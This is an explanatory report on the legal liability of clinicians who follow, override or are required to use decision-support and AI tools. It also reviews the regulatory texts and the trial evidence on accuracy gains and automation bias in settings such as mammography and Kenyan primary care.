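The mock-juror experiments were about the doctor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to the hospital after an adverse event, an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* summarises their two studies. In the first, people held the hospital more responsible when the event involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. They also said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action.

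The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task and the doctor had only a limited oversight role. In the second, the AI produced an answer and the doctor then reviewed it or built on it. Choi's team calls this "sequential", although the eye doctor's sequential use went in the opposite order, with the doctor judging first. In the third, which the team calls "interactive", the doctor actively combined the AI's output with her own independent assessment.

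People held the hospital significantly less responsible under the interactive arrangement and said they would be less likely to complain. A hospital that asks doctors only to approve an AI's answers may therefore face more anger after a mistake than one whose doctors form their own view.

These findings are compatible with the lighter blame for doctors who follow a tool, since some of the blame may move to the hospital that supplied the software. But the experiments cannot show that this happens, because they measured blame for doctors and hospitals separately. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for a mistake. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in radiology, cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

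Stated intentions to complain or sue are also a poor guide to how many people will do so. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care* surveyed people in Britain about harm from NHS care or lack of access to it. Of the 988 who reported harm, 17.0% had made a formal complaint, 4.8% had contacted a solicitor and 2.1% had claimed compensation.

### Why following can be safer for the doctor

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely the doctor is to be found liable if that happens. Overriding the tool can reduce the risk of harm while making the doctor more likely to be found liable if harm occurs.

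Suppose that following a tool would harm 10 patients in 100, overriding it would harm 7, and every harmed patient sues. Suppose also that jurors respond as they did in the 2025 bleed case, finding against the doctor 50% of the time when she and the tool were both wrong and 72.9% of the time when only she was. Following the tool would then lead to 5.0 verdicts against her, and overriding it to 5.1. Overriding would spare three patients from harm but slightly increase her legal risk. At these rates, overriding would have to reduce harm by more than about 31% to lower that risk.

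Telling jurors the error rates would not remove this imbalance. With the lower percentages from the same case, 34.0% and 48.8%, either choice would lead to about 3.4 verdicts against her. That is fewer than before, but she would still gain nothing by choosing the option that is safer for her patients.

This pressure does harm when a clinician has good reason to think the tool is wrong. If she overrides it correctly, she is unlikely to get any legal credit, because a patient who avoids a needless biopsy has no reason to sue and no jury hears what she did. The patient may even trust her less, as happened to the radiologist who saw less risk than the AI.

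In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, participants worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, which may make it easy to find evidence against a doctor who overrode the AI.

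Doctors who are aware of the risk do not necessarily give in to it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that detects brain bleeds. Only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and 12 thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. They evidently did not feel bound to believe the software. But a radiologist who distrusts an alert might still report a possible bleed to protect herself, and a survey about trust would not reveal that.

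### How closely mock jurors resemble a court

Most of these participants read a short scenario and answered alone. In an American trial, each side would call its own medical expert. The plaintiff's expert might say that any careful radiologist would have looked again after the alert, and the defence's expert might explain how often the software is wrong. The 2025 experiment suggests that such evidence could matter a great deal, but its participants were told an error rate as fact, and nobody disputed it.

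In an older study that came closer to a real trial, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a national sample of adults a DVD of a mock malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis. They varied whether the patient had many or few symptoms, whether the doctor decided to operate, and whether he had used a diagnostic aid. Jurors were more likely to side with the doctor if his decision matched the symptoms, and whether he had used the aid made no difference to the verdict. However, jurors who found the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied the aid than if he had followed it.

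Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) gave a less reassuring early account of the same study in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, a conference abstract based on 655 jurors. They reported more verdicts against a doctor who ignored an aid that indicated appendicitis. The later journal article is the better source on the verdicts. Both versions agree about punishment, though only the 249 jurors who found the doctor liable answered that question.

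The filmed trial suggests that effects may be smaller in court than in short written stories. Jurors who watch a whole trial also consider other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms, and may give the tool less weight. But the aid in the film was a simple scoring rule, and jurors today may expect more from AI, so the result may not apply to AI tools.

Deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. Suppose twelve jurors form their first opinions independently, at the rates from the 2025 bleed case. Before discussion, at least seven would favour the plaintiff in about 56% of juries if the radiologist had no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had found the bleed. If the initial majority usually won, the gap between the two cases would be wider in jury verdicts than in individual jurors' opinions. But a juror who knew about false alerts might persuade the rest and narrow the gap. These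 experiments tested neither possibility.

Tacconelli and colleagues rely on simulations because, they say, there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Many malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers on both sides consider what a jury would probably decide when they negotiate. Expectations about jurors can therefore influence doctors before there are many verdicts to confirm them, for example through hospital policies and insurers' advice.

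## What does the law ask of a clinician who follows, overrides or must use a tool?

The law requires a clinician to give the care that a reasonable clinician would have given in the same circumstances, whether she follows a tool, overrides it or must use it. Neither her decision to follow or override the tool nor an employer's order to use it determines whether she met that standard. Newer rules on decision-support tools mostly put duties on hospitals and software makers.

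### Negligence

Most malpractice claims allege negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that her care fell below the required standard, and that this caused him harm. Nobody disputes that a GP owes a duty to her own patient, so most cases depend on the other two points.

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual standard of care as what a conscientious average doctor would have done in the actual situation. Courts look to guidelines and accepted practice to determine this. In England, the *Bolam* case of 1957 protects doctors whose actions a responsible body of medical opinion would support. In 1997, the House of Lords added in *Bolitho* that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Following a guideline therefore strengthens a doctor's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

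Causation is often harder to prove. Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 40 of every 100 men like the GP's patient. If he has to show that the delay probably caused his damage, he loses, because 40% is less than half. According to Wei and colleagues, France, Italy and many US states also compensate patients for a "loss of chance", so he might receive some compensation there. In 2005 the House of Lords refused such compensation to an English patient whose doctor had failed to refer him when he had cancer.

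Courts developed these tests without AI in mind. Few negligence cases have involved medical AI, so most claims about how courts will treat its advice are predictions based on the general tests.

### The doctor who followed a wrong tool

The GP skips the scan because her patient has a low score and a negative blood test, and she misses a clot. A court would ask whether a reasonable GP who saw the same leg would have accepted the result. The guideline supports her decision, unless something about the leg should have made her doubt the score. If the swelling had spread to his thigh by the time she discharged him, she could not easily rely on a score she had worked out that morning.

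Wei and colleagues predict that a doctor's agreement with an AI system will count as initial evidence that she was not negligent, unless the system was wrong in a way that a diligent doctor would have noticed. They expect this argument to grow stronger as the system becomes more accurate. The doctor could also argue that defective software misled her and that its manufacturer should pay.

The concern is greatest for systems that give no explanation, because the doctor can tell a good recommendation from a bad one only by examining the patient herself. If agreeing with the system is legally safer, she has a reason to stop relying on that examination. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors make choices to avoid lawsuits instead of to help patients. The mock-juror experiments are consistent with this concern, but their results are not actual court verdicts.

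### The doctor who overrode a right one

If a tool shows "DVT likely" and a GP sends the patient home with a clot, her mistake is not automatically negligent. A court would ask whether a reasonable GP could have ruled out a clot from what she saw and heard.

A doctor who skipped the scan for a patient the score labelled "likely" to have a clot would need a reason that concerned this patient. Most people labelled "likely" have no clot, but that is why doctors order the scan, so it would not explain why she skipped it. A note made at the time would be more convincing than an explanation she gave after he sued.

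Doctors who see dozens of warnings a day can't write a careful note about each one. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argued that excessive drug warnings may increase the malpractice risk of doctors who ignore them or switch them off. Software vendors decide how many warnings to show, and they may resist cutting the number because they also fear lawsuits, which leaves doctors with the risk of dismissing a warning that mattered.

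Wei and colleagues also see an imbalance between the two mistakes. A doctor who agrees with a wrong system may share liability with its manufacturer or pass it on entirely, but there is no defect to blame when the doctor disagrees with a correct system.

### The doctor whose employer required the tool

A GP whose employer requires her to consult a tool still makes the decision herself, so a court would judge her use of the output as if she had chosen to consult the tool. If she did not consult it, the patient's lawyer could cite the employer's rule against her, although employers sometimes demand more than the law does.

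The case is harder when a clinician is strictly required to follow a tool, as with the clinic rule against scanning after a low score and a negative blood test. A court could treat the rule as evidence of how careful clinics work, but not as a replacement for the standard of care. If the GP thinks this man needs a scan, her safest course is probably to ask for an exception and record the answer. If her manager refuses, much of the blame may shift to the clinic.

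The patient can often sue the employer anyway. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence, and a hospital may also be at fault for choosing a poor tool or failing to maintain it. In many European systems, according to Wei and colleagues, claims against hospitals usually rest on contract. The law then typically presumes fault, so the hospital must prove that its care was adequate. Patients also tend to have longer to sue, such as ten years instead of five in Italy. In the United States, a contract with the doctor makes little difference.

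Regulators are also paying more attention to employers. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, approved a report after a two-year examination of how third parties, including employers, influence doctors' clinical judgement (Hooper Lundy, *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, 2026). An employer's order to follow a tool's score regardless of the patient would raise the same concern.

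### The American non-discrimination rule

Several newer texts deal with decision-support tools directly, and most address somebody other than the individual doctor.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US non-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, practices and others that receive federal health funding | In force |
| US medical boards' policy on AI | Doctors and licensing boards | Advisory |
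| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Software makers | Advisory, revised in January 2026 |
| US certification rule for health records | Makers of certified record software | Drops some decision-support duties from 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Manufacturers | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |

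Section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars health organisations that receive federal money from using a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The regulation's definition includes "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so it covers a Wells score on paper as well as an AI system. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties have applied since May 2025. The section does not require organisations to tell patients about the tool.

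The rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024). A doctor who owns her practice may therefore have to comply herself, while for an employed doctor the duty normally falls on the hospital. Developers do not have this duty merely because they sell a tool. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) warn in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* that such a rule could lead doctors to use AI less for disadvantaged patients.

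In June, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that a court had struck out provisions of the wider regulation to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. Section 92.210 was not one of those provisions, and the rest of the regulation remained in force.

The second event, on 23 July, may matter more for algorithms. The federal health department, HHS, ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it, as a biased algorithm is likely to do. The change did not repeal section 92.210, but the regulation is enforced through methods taken from Title VI and other civil rights laws, so officials may now be less likely to act against a tool that unintentionally works worse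 for one racial group. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Even if officials enforce the rule vigorously, it does little for the man with the missed clot. He would have to show that the tool treated him worse because of a protected characteristic, not just that it was wrong.

### What medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) states in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should answer for any harm. It adds that the more a tool's functions resemble the practice of medicine, the more closely a board should examine how the physician used it.

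A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Simply carrying it out may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document her reasons and be ready to defend them, generally by showing that following it would not have met the standard of care. This differs from a workplace rule that requires a reason only for an override. If boards applied the policy evenly, doctors could no longer avoid explaining themselves by following the recommendation.

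FSMB also expects doctors to know about a tool's design and training data. If an algorithm is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer. Many doctors will struggle to do this, and a federal rule may make it harder. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule, published on 28 October, removes the requirement that certified record software support background information about decision-support tools. It also removes requirements for managing those tools' risks. Hospitals can still demand both in their contracts, but a small practice may have little power to negotiate.

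The boards' policy fits compulsory use badly. It says that doctors accept responsibility once they choose to use AI, but a doctor who is required to use it has made no such choice. It also says that doctors should obtain a patient's consent before using a tool in that patient's care. If the patient refuses and the employer allows no exceptions, the doctor can't follow both the policy and the employer's mandate.

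Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected in 2024 to both the federal rule and the boards' policy. Law360 quotes him saying of the federal rule, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". He was right that neither text puts the burden on developers, but "solely" is an overstatement, because the federal rule also binds hospitals, and a board's decision to hold a doctor accountable does not stop a patient from suing someone else.

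The policy is not binding, as JD Supra notes, but it matters because the federation represents 71 boards with power over doctors' licences. The federation has announced a new group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group will focus on tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor, but will also consider decision support and consent.

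### The FDA and tools a doctor can check

The FDA regulates medical products, not how doctors practise. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device under an exemption Congress created in 2016.

To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes one, which requires that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A simple score calculator could therefore be exempt, but software that looks for brain bleeds on a scan could not.

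The FDA's January 2026 guidance replaced the 2022 version. The agency now plans to ease enforcement for certain tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Clinicians may therefore see more software that offers one answer but has not gone through the FDA's device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) notes that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

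The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician can check the software's recommendation and disagree. A hospital that orders clinicians to follow the recommendation removes that safeguard, but this may not change the software's legal status, because the criterion concerns the purpose the maker intended. A lawyer could also use the same criterion against a doctor who deferred, by asking why she didn't check the reasoning of software designed to let her do so.

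### State laws on disclosure and review

Some American states have added their own duties. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence, but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires health providers to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them.

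The Texas law can apply to a tool that only the doctor sees, whereas the California law concerns what reaches the patient. Both make the clinician's review important, which could make it harder for her to argue later that she simply trusted the software.

### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A hospital that never let doctors depart from the output would have trouble meeting that requirement.

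These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The revised Product Liability Directive will apply sooner. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so tools on sale before then can remain under the older rules. Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the new directive expressly treats software as a product.

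A patient's claim would still depend on whether the software was "defective", which under the directive means that it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues say lawyers could dispute whether software that misses a lesion meets this definition, because the problem might be poor performance rather than a lack of safety. Every diagnostic tool misses some cases, so proving that the software missed the patient's lesion would not be enough to show a defect.

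Few people went to court under the older European product liability rules. Wei and colleagues cite a study that counted 547 litigated cases in 25 countries between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year. They blame the cost of litigation, which rises with the complexity of the technology, and expect patients to pursue doctors or hospitals instead. The revised directive is meant to make claims easier. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. It is too early to know how many patients this will help.

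### Shields and the right to override

In 2011, Greenberg and Ridgely considered a different solution, a law protecting doctors from liability when they use decision support. Before any such law, they wanted experts to agree on which drug interactions should trigger a warning, and professional societies and regulators to endorse the list. They left open whether legal protection would be wise or practical.

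A legal shield that protected only doctors who followed an approved tool would add to the legal pressure to follow it, even when a doctor had good reason to think the tool was wrong. A shield that also covered well-reasoned overrides would avoid adding to that pressure, but courts would have to decide which reasons were good enough, much as they do now.

Another proposal, the RISE Act, would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in the US Congress in June 2025. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about their systems. Professionals would keep their duty of care. Doctors would be better informed, but patients harmed by a doctor's use of the software would have fewer parties to sue.

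Contracts can have a similar effect without any new law. Campaigners said in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that patients may struggle to find out who is responsible for harm from AI. They cited research raising concerns that some vendors write broad protections for themselves into their contracts.

A legal right to override a tool would have to stop employers from punishing a doctor for a reasonable override and stop courts from treating the override itself as proof of fault. Article 14 of the AI Act does neither, because it requires only that the person overseeing the system be able to override it. The American boards' policy expects doctors to depart from bad advice but cannot prevent a hospital from dismissing them for doing so.

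### Whether the clinician's liability has fallen

The main change is that patients and regulators can take action against more parties. The revised European directive gives patients a clearer way to bring claims against software makers, and the American non-discrimination rule lets officials act against a hospital over the tools it uses. Neither lowers the standard of care for doctors, and doctors have more to explain under the boards' policy.

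Another defendant can still reduce what a doctor or her insurer pays. Suppose a court awards a patient €100,000 and finds the doctor 60% responsible and the software maker 40%. If the two can split the damages, her share falls to €60,000. But the court has still found her negligent, and her licensing board can act against her. In many legal systems, the patient could also collect the full €100,000 from the doctor or her insurer, leaving the insurer to recover the maker's €40,000.

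The new European rules may help patients more than doctors. A GP who reasonably followed a defective tool may not have been negligent, so her patient might previously have received nothing. The patient may now have a claim against the manufacturer. The rules don't help a GP who overrode a tool's correct advice, because the product had no defect and the decision was hers.

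## How much accuracy do tools add, and how much is lost when clinicians follow wrong advice?

Decision-support tools can make clinicians more accurate. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more breast cancers. In Kenya, clinicians with an AI checker made fewer errors, although their patients did not clearly do better. But when researchers tested clinicians on cases where the software was wrong, many followed its advice, and some missed cancers they had found without it. These tests contain far more wrong advice than a good tool gives in practice, so they are better evidence of how readily clinicians defer than of how many patients are harmed.

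### Counting the gain in 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinician and a tool each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. She is right about 850 and the tool about 900, but they make some of their mistakes on different patients.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 795 | 55 | 850 |
| Clinician wrong | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tool could correct her on 105 patients and mislead her on 55. If she follows 70% of the helpful advice and 20% of the harmful advice, on average she gains 73.5 correct diagnoses and loses 11. With the tool, she diagnoses about 912 patients correctly, about 62 more than she would without it.

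If she always followed the tool, she would be right in about 900 cases. She does better only because she accepts good advice more often than bad. If she couldn't tell them apart and accepted half of each, she would be right in about 875, and her patients would be better off if she always followed the tool. A clinician who accepts 70% of the helpful corrections is right more often than one who always follows the tool, as long as she accepts fewer than about 43% of the harmful ones.

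The tool may be less accurate at a new hospital, where the patients or the equipment differ. Suppose it is right about only 800 patients there. The clinician would get 80 of those patients wrong, but she would be right about 130 others whom the tool gets wrong.

| How she uses the tool | Right at the first hospital | Right at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 850 | 850 |
| Adopts 70% of helpful and 20% of harmful corrections | About 912 | 880 |
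| Always follows it | 900 | 800 |

Clinicians who always follow the tool now do worse than they would without it, but those who follow it selectively still do better. Hospitals do sometimes use tools that perform badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

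Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. The same review describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from it.

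These sums count every mistake equally, but a missed clot is usually worse than a needless scan. A tool that prevents ten needless scans and causes one missed clot could have a positive net gain and still do more harm than good.

### More cancers found in Sweden

The best evidence of a gain in practice comes from MASAI, a trial of AI in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

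*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors then diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

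| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The results were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

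These are net results, so they include any harm from automation bias. If a radiologist missed a cancer because the software had not marked it, and the cancer appeared before the next screening, it counted against the AI group. The AI group still had higher sensitivity and no loss of specificity. But the AI changed both what radiologists saw and how many of them read each mammogram, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

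The trial also leaves unclear how much the extra detections helped the women. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of such harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one AI system in one country.

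### Fewer errors in Nairobi, without a clear benefit to patients

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult software uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to check the officers' notes as they type. A green tick means it has found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice they can choose to open. A red pop-up blocks them until they acknowledge it, but they can then keep their original decision.

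In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to see the software's alerts, while it ran silently for the rest. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

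The benefit was smaller when clinicians ignored the alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians who saw the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed some of the clinicians' colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. The median visit was also longer in the AI group, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

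OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 40% of patients answered. Their reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere.

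A second study at Penda, a randomised trial run between April and July 2025, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

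The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Treatment rarely failed even without AI, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from colleagues who had the tool. Records were again better in the AI group, where experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

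The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those 716 must have involved advice rated safe and appropriate, so the main problem was probably that clinicians did not fully act on good advice. The trial, unlike the earlier rollout, offered no extra incentive to use the tool.

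### Mammograms that the software got wrong

The Swedish and Kenyan results combine cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong. To measure what happens when it is wrong, researchers need many examples of its mistakes.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers chose the cases to include 28 real mistakes by the tool, which had failed to mark 14 cancers and had wrongly marked 14 cases without cancer.

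On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Their omission errors with the tool included some cancers that they had reported without it.

In the 14 cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers were less likely to suspect cancer with the AI than without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six readers had marked a suspicious area without AI. The tool then marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers still suspected cancer. The low scores may have reassured the readers, and having seen the case before could also have helped them.

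Eye tracking showed that the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on images with a missed cancer when they used AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it). That drop of about 6% is much smaller than the fall in detection, so readers probably also judged some of what they saw differently. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers had little experience with AI and that the researchers tested only one company's software.

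Other studies of AI in mammography found improvements. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised general radiologists' detection rate to about that of specialists. These findings are compatible with Taib's, because a tool can help radiologists overall and still make them worse at detecting the cancers it misses.

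Wrong diagnostic suggestions can mislead clinicians more strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

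AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study by Filippo Pesapane's team in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus an explanation. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

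Answering before they saw the AI's advice therefore gave radiologists little protection, though the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. The first may include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI, whereas the second covers only those who had already answered correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* has the same weakness as the first rate, because it counts any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as bias.

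Clinicians can be misled as easily by human advice as by AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### When patients' results contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 article in PLOS Digital Health led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, reports two experiments on whether doctors notice that a tool is wrong when patients don't respond as it predicts. Doctors treated imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug, but the labels were wrong.

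In the first experiment, the drug had the same moderate effect in both groups. Most doctors still gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive and concluded that the drug worked better for them. The doctors' general attitude to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability made no clear difference.

Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that patients in the second experiment recovered at the same rate with or without the drug, but the doctors did not realise the drug had no effect. They did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study.

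Viñas attributes the result partly to causal illusion, the mistaken belief that one event causes another. The doctors' choices may have strengthened the illusion. Suppose a treatment has no effect and half of all patients recover anyway. A doctor who treats 80 of 100 "sensitive" patients and 40 of 100 others will see 40 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 20 in the second, although the recovery rate is 50% in both. The larger number of recoveries among "sensitive" patients can make the label seem correct.

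The experiments did not show how long the illusion would last in practice. Doctors usually know something about a drug before they prescribe it, and they can discuss surprising results with colleagues. The researchers accept that the effect may be weaker outside the experiments, particularly in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment, but they expect it to matter in general practice.

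### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a clinician catch a wrong recommendation by showing what it was based on. Pesapane's team tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. When radiologists saw the AI's rating before judging, they followed 36.1% of wrong ratings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they judged first, they changed a correct answer in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

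The true benefit of the heatmaps may be smaller. In the team's adjusted analysis, the odds of following a wrong rating were 44% lower with heatmaps, equivalent to a fall in the rate from 36.1% to about 24%. The study also had only six radiologists, and they saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after they had read every mammogram twice.

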